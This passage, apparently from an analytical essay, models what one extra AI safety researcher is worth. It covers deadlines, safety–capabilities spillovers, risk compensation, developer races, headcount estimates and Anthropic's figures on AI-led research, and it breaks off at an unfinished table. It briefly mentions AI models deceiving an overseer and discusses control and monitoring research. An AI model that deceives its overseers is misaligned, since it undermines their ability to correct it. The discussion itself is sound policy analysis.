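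If the deadline is strict, those hours matter only if the field would otherwise have missed it by less than that amount of time. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the solution would otherwise come in the year after the deadline, with every moment in that year equally likely. The extra researcher-year then has a 1.9 in 100,000 chance of making the solution arrive in time. This assumes that the extra work doesn't change what anyone else does. Cotton-Barratt points out that new work may attract others by showing that a problem is worth studying, or may lead them to do less by using up the best opportunities.

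### When to do the work

When safety research is done can matter as well as how much is done. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argued that people see distant dangers less clearly, so someone who studies a risk decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach. They may also do by hand what later tools would make easy. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done that early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

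Other work is worth more when it comes early. The sooner researchers learn that their field is heading in the wrong direction, the more effort they save, and early training is useful for more years. Ord thought that an hour of recruitment might produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research has to pass through many stages in order, which is another reason to start early, though he was less sure how much weight to give it. He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the first decade, and doing more of the specific research later.

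That advice assumed there was a lot of time left. The surveys Ord cited put the median date for a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years before most of the risk. Suppose a researcher spends one year recruiting three people who each need two years of training. If the deadline is 10 years away, the recruits supply 21 researcher-years of useful work. If it is three years away, they supply none, and the researcher would have done better to spend the year on research. Nearsightedness is also a smaller problem when the dangerous systems will closely resemble systems people can already study.

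Ord later added another reason for early research, which he credited to Cotton-Barratt. If the safety field is growing and nobody knows the deadline, an extra researcher matters most if the deadline is early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. In the running example, a researcher-year today adds 1/8,400 if the deadline is five years away and 1/30,000 if it is 10 years away. If the two are equally likely, 78 percent of the researcher-year's expected value comes from the earlier date. A funder who is unsure about the deadline should therefore favor work that could be useful within five years, even if 10 years is just as likely.

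The field is also less crowded while it is small. With a λ of 0.5, a researcher-year just before a five-year deadline would add 62 percent as much knowledge as one today, because the field would have 2,600 people by then. This is a fairly small reason to work sooner, and nearsightedness could easily outweigh it if the deadline were decades away.

### The case for faster development

A shorter window is bad for safety research, but it may not be bad overall. In the economic models in *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, faster technological development often lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever happens. If the world must pass through a dangerous stage, moving faster shortens it. At a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk is about 18 percent over 20 years and about 10 percent over 10 years.

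In this model, stopping progress permanently makes an eventual catastrophe certain, while growth makes societies richer and so leads them to pay for strong precautions sooner. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, jumping ahead by 10 years of technological progress raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent.

The argument changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Doubling the pace of development halves the dangerous period, so if it also exactly doubles the hazard per year, the total risk stays the same. If the hazard more than doubles, the total risk rises. According to a passage from the newer version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), even then the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk.

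The most important condition for the funder is that everything affecting the hazard must speed up together. *Existential Risk and Growth* gives an example in which technology makes the world more dangerous while safety measures improve on a fixed schedule. Speeding up technology alone can then reduce the chance of long-term survival to zero. Hiring only capabilities researchers similarly speeds up technology without speeding up safety.

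Growing both fields together could reduce other risks without reducing safety knowledge at the deadline. In the first row of the earlier table, growing both tenfold leaves that knowledge unchanged but cuts the time before the deadline from 10 years to 3.2. Suppose the world also faces a 1 percent annual risk of some other catastrophe, and advanced AI would remove that risk if it turned out well. The risk of that catastrophe before the deadline would fall from 9.5 percent to 3.1 percent.

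The balance between delay and exposure also depends on when the delay happens. In the scenario in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. A year's pause at the start adds only 0.018 to the cumulative hazard, because the early models are not very dangerous. Safety research during that year cuts the rest of the hazard from 1.386 to 0.493, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The paper sets the productivity of safety research to match a forecast of 40 percent, so these figures are not evidence that a pause would work this well.

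In the same scenario, meeting the proposed limit on monthly risk would take at least 17 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The developer has 30 months, counting 18 months of development and a year of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, the delay would not be enough to meet the limit, however the developer divided up the 30 months.

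Trammell and Aschenbrenner mainly argue against slowing all technology. They still favor measures that target particular risks and do little to slow general progress. Paying for one more safety researcher is such a measure, so a funder could accept their case for faster development and still make the grant.

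## Adjusting for the ways the two fields affect each other

So far, we have assumed that the funder's new researcher only adds to safety knowledge. In practice, safety research can also make models more capable, capabilities research can give safety researchers better models to study, and the two fields compete for many of the same people. AI companies may also respond to safer methods by building more dangerous systems. Some of these effects change the value of the hire by a few percent, and others could reduce it to zero.

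### Safety work that advances capabilities

A spillover is progress in one field that results from work in the other. To see how much it matters, suppose the chance of a good outcome rises with ln(S/C), as it does when the funder has log-uniform beliefs about the ratio the world needs. With 1,000 safety researchers (S) and 30,000 capabilities researchers (C), one more safety researcher raises ln(S/C) by 1/1,000. If the same person's work also advances capabilities as much as one average capabilities researcher does, that lowers ln(S/C) by 1/30,000. The net gain is

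1/1,000 − 1/30,000 ≈ 0.00097

so the researcher loses only about 3 percent of their value. The loss is small because there are already so many capabilities researchers that one more makes little difference. If they outnumbered safety researchers by only three to one, the loss would be 33 percent, and at parity the researcher would achieve nothing.

The deadline model gives a similar result. The researcher raises the safety field's knowledge by a fraction λ/S, while the spillover shortens the time available to the whole field by a fraction κ/C. The spillover therefore cancels a fraction (κ/λ) × (S/C) of the researcher's value. This is 3 percent if the two labor exponents are equal, and 5 percent if κ is 0.6 and λ is 0.4.

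These averages can mislead, because a single insight can matter far more than a typical year of work. Suppose one safety researcher-year in a thousand produces an insight worth as much to capabilities as a year's work by all 30,000 capabilities researchers. That insight would double the year's capabilities work, lowering ln(S/C) by 0.69. The expected loss per safety researcher-year is therefore 0.00069, or 69 percent of what a safety researcher adds. If one researcher-year in 500 produced such an insight, safety research would do more harm than good on average, even if the other 499 had no effect on capabilities. The harm is smaller if capabilities researchers would soon have found the insight themselves, as they often would with 30,000 people looking.

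Training from human feedback, which teaches a model to give answers people prefer, may be an insight of this kind. One forum post calls it both an alignment technique and a capabilities technique, and argues that people should compare how much it does for each. The post says the method helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a product, but not much with preventing a superintelligent system from killing everyone. Someone who expects today's methods to carry over to much more advanced systems would judge the method more favorably. Both sides can agree that it made models more useful, so they disagree mainly about how much it does for safety.

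Safety researchers can reduce the spillover through their choice of project. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness. A model can become more truthful by knowing more, by becoming better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or by becoming more honest. Knowing more is a gain in capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They also show that safety can improve with little gain in capability. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at anomaly detection (noticing unusual inputs), but researchers can also improve anomaly detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

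Before making a grant, a funder could ask what a capabilities team would do with the results. If the team would use them to build a much stronger model, the funder has a reason not to require prompt publication, even though publication usually reduces duplicated work.

### Capabilities work that helps safety

In 2023, Anthropic said that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most advanced models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the same year that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The argument is that some dangerous behavior, such as deceiving an overseer, may not appear in weaker models, and that some safety methods may not work on them. If so, capabilities researchers make safety researchers more productive.

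Even if safety researchers learn more from better models, adding capabilities researchers doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the deadline is 10 years away, and a safety researcher learns one unit a year for the first five years and three units a year for the last five, when the models are better. The total is 20 units. If the capabilities workforce doubles and κ is 0.5, each period shrinks from five years to 3.5. The better models arrive sooner, but the researcher has less time to study them, and the total falls to 14 units. The total would fall by the same 29 percent if the researcher learned no faster from better models.

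Faster capabilities work increases safety knowledge only if it brings useful models forward by more than dangerous ones. If the deadline stayed at 10 years, the safety researcher would have 6.5 years with the better models and would learn 23 units, 15 percent more than before. A capabilities researcher who builds better tools for running experiments might have this effect, but one who trains the most powerful models probably would not. If every unit of knowledge were worth the same, the safety researcher would become 15 percent more valuable. Under logarithmic returns, their value would not change, because the rest of the field would also learn 15 percent more.

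Gan includes this link in a model of the last stage before AI surpasses top human experts by letting the yield of safety research depend on AI capability. But Gan holds the yield constant in the calculations, so they don't estimate how much safety research benefits from better models.

A 2026 forum analysis provides some evidence about how often safety research needs the best models. It used an AI model to classify 477 safety papers and posts, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Under this classification, 64 percent reached their central result with no AI model or with models well behind the best available. In another 33 percent, stronger models improved the work, but the central result did not depend on them. Only 2.7 percent needed a frontier model, rising to 7.3 percent among the most cited quarter. Stronger models helped with most of the work on evaluations, but with little of the work on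 interpretability and none of the theory.

The classification is rough. When the analyst labeled ten papers by hand, five of the labels matched the AI model's, though none of the mismatches was about whether a paper needed a frontier model. The data also leave out unpublished work inside AI companies, where the need for the best models is probably greatest. A paper that used a two-year-old model still relied on earlier capabilities research. The figures suggest that most safety researchers could keep working for some time if capabilities stopped advancing, but not that they could have done the same work with the models of 2015.

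Hendrycks and Mazeika make a related argument against safety researchers advancing capabilities in order to study long-term problems. They argue that many important problems can be studied with existing models, and that the rest of the AI community will improve capabilities anyway. The headcounts support the second point. A safety researcher who switches to capabilities to build better models for colleagues to study increases the capabilities workforce by 0.003 percent and reduces the safety workforce by 0.1 percent.

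### Competition for people

The funder could recruit someone from outside AI or someone who now works on capabilities. When the outcome depends on ln(S/C), an outsider adds 1/S. Someone who moves from capabilities adds 1/S by joining safety and 1/C by leaving capabilities, so the move is worth 1 + S/C times as much as the outside hire. That is 3 percent more when capabilities researchers outnumber safety researchers thirty to one, and 100 percent more when the two fields are the same size.

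Even 3 percent is probably too high, because the company will usually fill the job. If it finds someone equally good from outside AI, the number of capabilities researchers does not fall and there is no bonus. If the replacement gets 90 percent as much done, the bonus is about 0.3 percent. If the replacement comes from safety research, two people have swapped jobs, and the funder gains only if the newcomer is better at safety work than the person who left safety.

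An exceptional recruit who does as much for capabilities as 30 average researchers, and whom the company cannot replace, would be worth twice as much as an outsider who does equally good safety work. Experience may also matter more than the effect on the capabilities field. If an outsider needs two years of training and the deadline is 10 years away, someone who can start at once will do 25 percent more useful work.

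Competition for people can also shrink the safety field. Suppose the capabilities workforce doubles, and 100 of the 30,000 new people come from safety research. The safety field falls from 1,000 to 900, so under logarithmic returns the next safety researcher is worth 11 percent more. The number of capabilities researchers therefore affects the value of a hire, even though it otherwise cancels out of the formula. But if the companies' hiring also raises researchers' pay by more than 11 percent, the funder will get less for each dollar than before.

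Safety recruits may also leave later for capabilities jobs. At a ratio of thirty to one, a year of capabilities work undoes about a thirtieth of a year of safety work. Someone who spends three years on safety and the next ten on capabilities contributes the equivalent of about 2.7 years of safety work, or 11 percent less than someone who leaves AI after the first three.

Leaving an AI company may have a downside that headcounts don't measure. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* points out that valuable employees can bargain for safer policies, for instance by threatening to quit. Former employees can't do this.

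### What developers do with a better safeguard

In the safety-usefulness tradeoff model, a developer can make its systems safer by making them less useful, but will give up only a limited amount of usefulness, which Redwood Research calls the safety budget. One way to get more safety is to find methods that give the same protection with less loss of usefulness, as many safety researchers do. The other is to increase the safety budget.

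Suppose a developer accepts a 10 percent loss of usefulness to monitor its model, and a researcher then finds a way to do the same monitoring with only a 5 percent loss. If the developer is still willing to lose 10 percent, it can add another safeguard, which makes the model safer. If it is content with the existing level of risk, it can keep the extra 5 percent of usefulness instead, and the model will be no safer than before.

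Redwood Research expects the model to work well for a developer that shares the researcher's concerns but has a competitor close behind, and for one that makes concessions to worried employees up to a fixed limit. In both cases, somebody who cares about the risk picks the safeguards that reduce it most for the resources they use. The model works badly when a company is trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, because the company then adopts whatever satisfies them and may leave a better method unused. In that situation, Redwood Research favors safeguards that outsiders can check and that still work when the company is not very motivated.

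Capabilities research can increase the safety budget. If each extra bit of progress is worth less to a developer than the one before, a faster developer will give up more of its progress for safety. Redwood Research thinks this effect is weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to other companies through products, new hires, conversation and hacking.

### When safer methods lead to greater risks

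People sometimes respond to a safer system by using it more dangerously, which economists call risk compensation. In a 1975 study, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Similarly, if training from human feedback makes models more reliable, a laboratory may feel comfortable releasing a more capable model.

*Notes on risk compensation* shows how strong the effect can be, even for a single laboratory with no competitors. People outside the laboratory first do an amount of safety work, s. The laboratory then chooses how capable a system to deploy, c, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

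e^(−c/s)

If all goes well, the laboratory's benefit is c + v, where v is how much it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. A catastrophe is worth zero. The laboratory therefore maximizes its expected benefit, e^(−c/s) × (c + v), by choosing c = s − v, or c = 0 if s is smaller than v.

If v is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is always 37 percent, because the laboratory responds to each improvement in safety with exactly enough extra capability to cancel it. If v is positive, which the post describes as more typical, additional safety work makes a catastrophe more likely once s exceeds v. But these results assume the laboratory can always gain from more capability. The table compares outcomes with and without a limit on useful capability when v is 1.

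| Safety work (s) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 1 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 1 | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 1 | 90% |

If there is a limit to how much capability a laboratory can use, safety work first makes a catastrophe more likely, because it leads the laboratory to deploy something. Further safety work then makes a catastrophe less likely, because the laboratory has no use for more capability. Aviation may have followed the same path. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much less dangerous without leading pilots to take many more risks.

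The size of the effect therefore depends on how much developers are holding back because of safety concerns. A commenter on the post doubted that they are holding back much now, in which case a safer method simply reduces the risk. The post's author guessed that this was right for now, but thought there was a good chance it would change. If a future system offered enormous benefits but posed a large risk, a developer might hold back a great deal, and a safety discovery could then lead it to go ahead.

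Rivalry can strengthen the offset, because a company that accepts more risk may overtake the others. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* introduces a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competition can erase the benefit of a safety breakthrough. In this model too, there is no offset when companies are already pushing performance as far as they practically can. Safety research may therefore be most useful when companies care little about safety, provided they adopt the results. In the model, a safety breakthrough can even increase risk overall, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions.

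*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people respond to the level of risk. Participants in a race chose between safe and unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on their position in the race rather than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. If companies behaved the same way, a safer method would not by itself lead them to take more chances. However, companies have more time, more expertise and much more at stake than the participants did.

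Nobody has measured how much of each safety gain AI developers offset by deploying more capable systems. If they offset half, the hire would be worth half as much, a far larger correction than the 3 percent for an average spillover. The funder can reduce the problem by choosing work that is hard to offset. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends improving the safety of systems that developers will deploy anyway, rather than more powerful ones that they are holding back out of fear. It also favors areas where developers respond slowly, since the risk is lower until they do. Evaluations that reveal a danger may even lead developers to hold back more.

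### Competition between developers

A developer can also respond by doing less safety work of its own. If a company plans to employ 100 safety researchers and the funder's researcher does the job of one of them, the company can move that employee to capabilities. Whether it does so depends partly on how hard it is competing.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises its chance of being the first to build AGI, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. Splitting the same total resources among more companies leads them to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. 30,000 capabilities researchers could therefore be more dangerous spread across ten companies than across two, although the headcount ratio would be the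 same.

The model also has a critical number of companies, above which they keep racing even though they no longer expect to gain from achieving AGI. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Extra resources for each company lower the risk below the critical number, where companies spend some of them on safety, and raise it above that number. A safety researcher is not a general resource, but becomes more like one if the company can respond by moving its own staff from safety to capabilities. In that case, the funder would do better to support work that the company would not otherwise have paid for.

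Economists disagree about whether more competitors increase the risk of a catastrophe. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, an earlier model by one of the same economists, Polborn (2025) found that the risk is highest with two competitors when they fear a catastrophe much more than they want to win. In that model, the least careful competitor determines the risk for everyone, and each one decides whether taking more risk is worth the better chance of winning. With N competitors, that chance improves in proportion to (N − 1)/N². This is 0.25 with two competitors, 0.22 with three and 0.09 with ten, so each competitor has less reason to be reckless in a larger field. In Gan's model, each laboratory races harder as others join if the industry's total hazard at a given pace does not depend on the number of laboratories. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard of its own,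 laboratories may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

New safeguards may also slow the cautious laboratories that adopt them and let reckless ones pull ahead, as *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues. The post recommends more work on policy, so that regulators can require every laboratory to use the same safeguards. The problem is smaller for a safeguard that takes almost no time or money to use.

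Faster safety progress could also make companies more willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh consider two companies that can either race or wait for safety to catch up with capability. The faster safety advances, the less profit they give up by waiting, so they can both keep waiting under a wider range of conditions. If an extra researcher speeds up safety, the companies' response may therefore add to the researcher's value. But even when safety advances very fast, each company still prefers to race if the danger is low enough and it expects the other to race.

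Gan's scenario suggests that much could depend on the companies' pace. Three racing laboratories spend 5 percent of their computing power on safety, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Requiring each to spend 25 percent lowers it to 54 percent. A common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research, set at the level best for the laboratories as a group, lowers it to 4 percent and stretches the period from 18 months to 69. The inputs are assumptions rather than estimates, but in a world like this, a researcher who helped the laboratories agree on such a limit and verify compliance could achieve far more than one who improved a safeguard.

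## Counting the two fields

Nobody has counted both fields in the same way, so the 1,000 safety researchers and 30,000 capabilities researchers in the running example are hard to check. Published figures come from counting staff at safety organizations, employees of AI companies, or conference papers. The figures differ partly because the people who produced them had different ideas of what safety research is.

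### Staff of safety organizations

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers work on AI safety. McAleese searched for AI safety organizations, with help from an AI research tool, and estimated each one's full-time equivalents from its team page, LinkedIn and its publications. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent. McAleese calls the final number for each organization an intuitive guess.

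The technical list has 604 full-time equivalents at 67 active organizations, including 50 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The non-technical list includes 50 at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the EU's AI law, and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Most people on the non-technical list work on policy or advocacy. If there are 30,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio of safety workers to capabilities researchers is one to 50 counting only the technical list and one to 27 counting both lists.

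A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at AI safety organizations. The researcher said that many academics work on safety without using that label, and that the list also omitted a number of Chinese groups. It listed 10 people at the researcher's center, where the researcher would have counted about 18. McAleese agreed that the total is only a proxy for the size of the field, and considered adding a category for people who divide their time between safety and other work. Another commenter noticed that McAleese had consistently revised past years' counts upward, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100 percent higher than the current count, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff.

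McAleese also estimated that technical staff had grown by 21 percent a year. This is probably too low, because McAleese assumed that each organization had always had its present number of staff. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety researchers in every year from 2010 onward. McAleese acknowledged that this makes the early figures too high.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, is fairly confident that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. He bases this estimate on his knowledge of the organizations in the field, not on a count.

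### Employees of AI companies

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued that AI companies employ very few people to make their systems safe. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson roughly estimated that about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI work full time on safety, or about 3.4 percent.

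Those other employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If two thirds of them work on capabilities, the ratio is 1:19, and if one third do, it is between 1:9 and 1:10. Mentat adds that OpenAI reportedly planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. If many of the new hires work in sales, the safety share of staff could fall while the balance between the two research fields stays the same.

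Mentat also points out that Olson's figure leaves "safety" undefined, and the count depends heavily on the definition. McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, for a total of 85, and did not list xAI. McAleese also counted 20 people working on governance at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Including governance, McAleese's total for OpenAI is 25, while Mentat gives about 200. Six months of hiring is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. McAleese looked for teams working full time on technical safety or interpretability, and judged their size largely from published research. A broader count might include people who write rules for a model's behavior or stop customers from misusing it.

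Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers five large AI companies and puts safety teams at less than 5 percent of all staff at one and less than 1 percent at another. It lists many kinds of safety team at these companies, from interpretability to trust and safety. Meta has some separate alignment teams but also integrates safety work into capabilities research, so counting only its safety teams would miss some of that work.

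The hardest people to classify may be those who adjust a trained model until it behaves as its developers want. Arb Research calls this iterative alignment and estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents work on it "in some sense", mostly in the teams that prepare models for release. Much of this work also makes models more useful. If 500 such people work at Olson's four companies and none of them is among the 373, counting them as safety staff would change the ratio from one to 28 to about one to 12.

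### Papers at conferences

A count of papers can include work by researchers outside safety organizations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) describes the AI Safety Research Tracker, a dataset of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

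| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

By this count, the ratio of safety papers to other papers for 2026 is one to 11. But the other papers include work on fairness and truthfulness, which some people would call safety and few would call capabilities research, so the ratio of safety to capabilities papers must be higher.

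Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, resistance to inputs designed to fool a model has 298, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, has 286. Only nine papers are about control, which covers methods meant to make a model safe to use even if it is working against its developers.

Most of the growth came from outside specialist safety organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were connected to a safety organization or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available full text were. Papers without such a connection therefore account for about 85 percent of the increase. The tracker's creators estimate that they missed about 10 percent of affiliations, which is too few to change this conclusion. This supports the complaint that McAleese's count leaves out much of the field.

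The list omits very roughly 3,200 people, if the 600 technical staff wrote the 150 connected papers and the people who wrote the other 804 published at the same rate. Adding the 600 gives a total of 3,800, which agrees with Todd's "thousands". The estimate is probably too high, because safety organizations publish much of their work as reports and blog posts and so produce fewer conference papers per person. The two lists of organizations also differ, and many of the outsiders may work on safety only part of the time.

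For both fields, the conferences leave out workshop papers, preprints, rejected work and whatever companies keep secret. If half of all safety research and a fifth of other research appeared at these conferences, the true ratio of safety to other research would be about one to 27, close to the ratio for company staff.

The trend may also reflect a change in how researchers describe their work. The model classified each paper using only its title and abstract, so the same experiment could count as capabilities research in 2019 and as safety research in 2026 if researchers had begun to present it that way. The model's reasoning for each paper is public, so others can look for such cases.

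### Capabilities researchers worldwide

No one appears to have compiled a worldwide list of capabilities researchers like McAleese's list for safety. Counts of company staff are a poor substitute because they include people who do no research and leave out universities and most of the world's companies. Counts of conference papers are also a poor substitute because they leave out unpublished work.

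The evidence about growth is slightly better. A commenter on McAleese's count noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the number of machine learning papers had roughly doubled every two years, and inferred that the capabilities field was growing by 30 to 40 percent a year. If it grows by 35 percent a year and the safety field by 21 percent, a ratio of one safety researcher to 30 capabilities researchers falls to one to 52 in five years. Yet the safety share of conference papers has risen every year since 2021. Both trends could be real if academics are taking up safety faster than safety organizations are hiring. McAleese's overestimate of early safety staff may also explain the apparent fall in the staff ratio.

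### Effect on the value of the next hire

Two of the earlier outcome functions are especially sensitive to the ratio. In one, the number of safety researchers needed per capabilities researcher is uniformly distributed between zero and 1/15. In the other, the number of capabilities researchers that one safety researcher can offset is uniformly distributed between zero and 120. The table shows results for three of the ratios, with the safety field fixed at 1,000 people and values again in chances per 100,000.

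| Basis for the ratio | Ratio | Value of the next hire if the number needed is uniform from 0 to 1/15 | Value of the next hire if the number offset is uniform from 0 to 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other company staff | 1 to 28 | 54 | 23 |
| Two thirds of other company staff | 1 to 19 | 79 | 16 |
| All other conference papers | 1 to 11 | 0 | 9 |

Leaving a third of the other staff out of the capabilities count raises the value of the hire by almost half under the first assumption and lowers it by almost a third under the second. The zero appears because a ratio of one to 11 is already better than one to 15, the most demanding requirement under the first assumption, so success is certain and another researcher adds nothing. Few people who work on AI risk would accept that conclusion, so a funder who reached it should question the assumption as well as the count.

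If beliefs about the required work are log-uniform, the value of another safety researcher depends on the number of safety researchers but not on the number of capabilities researchers. With a range of 10 to 100,000 researchers, the next hire raises the chance that enough work gets done by 18 in 100,000 when the field has 600 people and by 2.9 in 100,000 when it has 3,800. Counting academics outside the safety organizations therefore cuts the value to about a sixth. A survey of those academics would be more useful to this funder than a count of capabilities researchers.

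The funder could also count only the people working on the new researcher's topic. McAleese's list has 122 staff at interpretability organizations and 11 at control organizations. If returns are logarithmic within each topic, the value of an extra researcher depends on the proportional increase in that topic's work, which is 11 times as large for control as for interpretability. Counting the conference papers instead, 657 on interpretability and nine on control, gives a factor of 73. Neither figure is reliable. Control researchers may publish mostly outside these conferences, and McAleese put all 40 of Anthropic's technical safety staff under interpretability, although Arb Research also lists a control team at Anthropic.

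### Questions to ask about a published ratio

- Do both sides use the same unit? Olson's figures compare safety staff with all staff. If policy advisers count toward safety, people who lobby against AI regulation arguably belong on the other side. The same applies to computing power, which should be compared with computing power and not with people.

- How does the count treat part-time work? McAleese listed 25 full-time equivalents at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Someone who works there replied that perhaps a quarter of its work concerns the risks of highly advanced AI, which would be about six. A correction proposed for the 2022 count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, had put the centre at five, with a range of two to 15.

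- How relevant is the work to severe risks? *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* left out safety and ethics research aimed at other harms, even though some of it may help indirectly. The creators of the tracker wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed. A funder worried about catastrophe may therefore need a smaller number than the 999 papers of 2026.

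- How good is the work? The creator of the database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* collected close to 4,000 papers and thought that most were not substantive. This changes the ratio only if the share of weak work differs between the two fields. It may not change the value of a hire either. If only 400 of 1,000 safety researchers do useful work, and the recruit has a 40 percent chance of joining them, the expected addition under logarithmic returns is 0.4/400, which is still 0.001. The recruit's own ability matters much more. A commenter on the 2022 count thought that 20 people out of 400 might produce half of all progress, in which case each of them would achieve 19 times as much as each of the others.

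- Does anyone appear twice? McAleese first listed the research group Apart Research under two entries, of 10 and 40 people, and later replaced them with one entry of 30. The AI Security Institute and Epoch AI are on both the technical and the non-technical lists, which is correct only if different staff do the two kinds of work. With papers, the risk comes from joint authorship. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had an author on 107, so adding up every organization's papers would count many of them more than once.

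## Valuing human researchers when AI systems do much of the research

The running example counts only people. In August 2026, Anthropic alone had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its main internal platform, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. That matches the total number of capabilities researchers in our example. An agent may be doing something as small as fixing a line of code, so it doesn't count as a researcher. But a headcount that leaves out agents and the computing power they run on is a poor guide to how fast either field is moving.

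### What Anthropic measured

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records from July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Its model Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises.

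By August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from about 1 percent in March. It collaborated on or led more than 90 percent, and did none of the work with full autonomy. These figures depend on Claude's judgment of its own role. They also measure shares of work rather than progress. The work Claude led may include many routine tasks, and so may contribute less than 26 percent of the progress.

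The company also reported that in one week in July, safety research received 6 percent of the computing power used for AI research. Within the research that AI carried out, safety's share was 12 percent. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted work that equally advances safety and capability as capability work. It also left out the computing power used to run its safety classifiers. IT之家 notes the company's warning that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure the effort going into safety.

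*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that computing power is worth tracking because it is among the most verifiable inputs to AI research. An outsider may struggle to tell whether an engineer works on safety but can at least check how many chips a company has, although it is harder to find out what those chips are used for.

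According to Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if half of the spending goes to AI research, safety's 6 percent would cost about $1.2 billion a year, ten times the pay of 600 technical safety researchers at an illustrative $200,000 each.

### Can labor replace computing power?

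The value of a researcher without much computing power depends on how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company minimizing its research costs will raise its computing power per worker by σ percent. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

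Suppose a team with one unit of labor (L) and one unit of computing power (K) produces one unit of research. If the two inputs start out equally important, a standard formula for the team's output is

output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows what happens if the team gets more labor, human or artificial, and no more computing power.

| Elasticity σ | Output with ten times the labor | Output with unlimited labor |
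|---|---|---|
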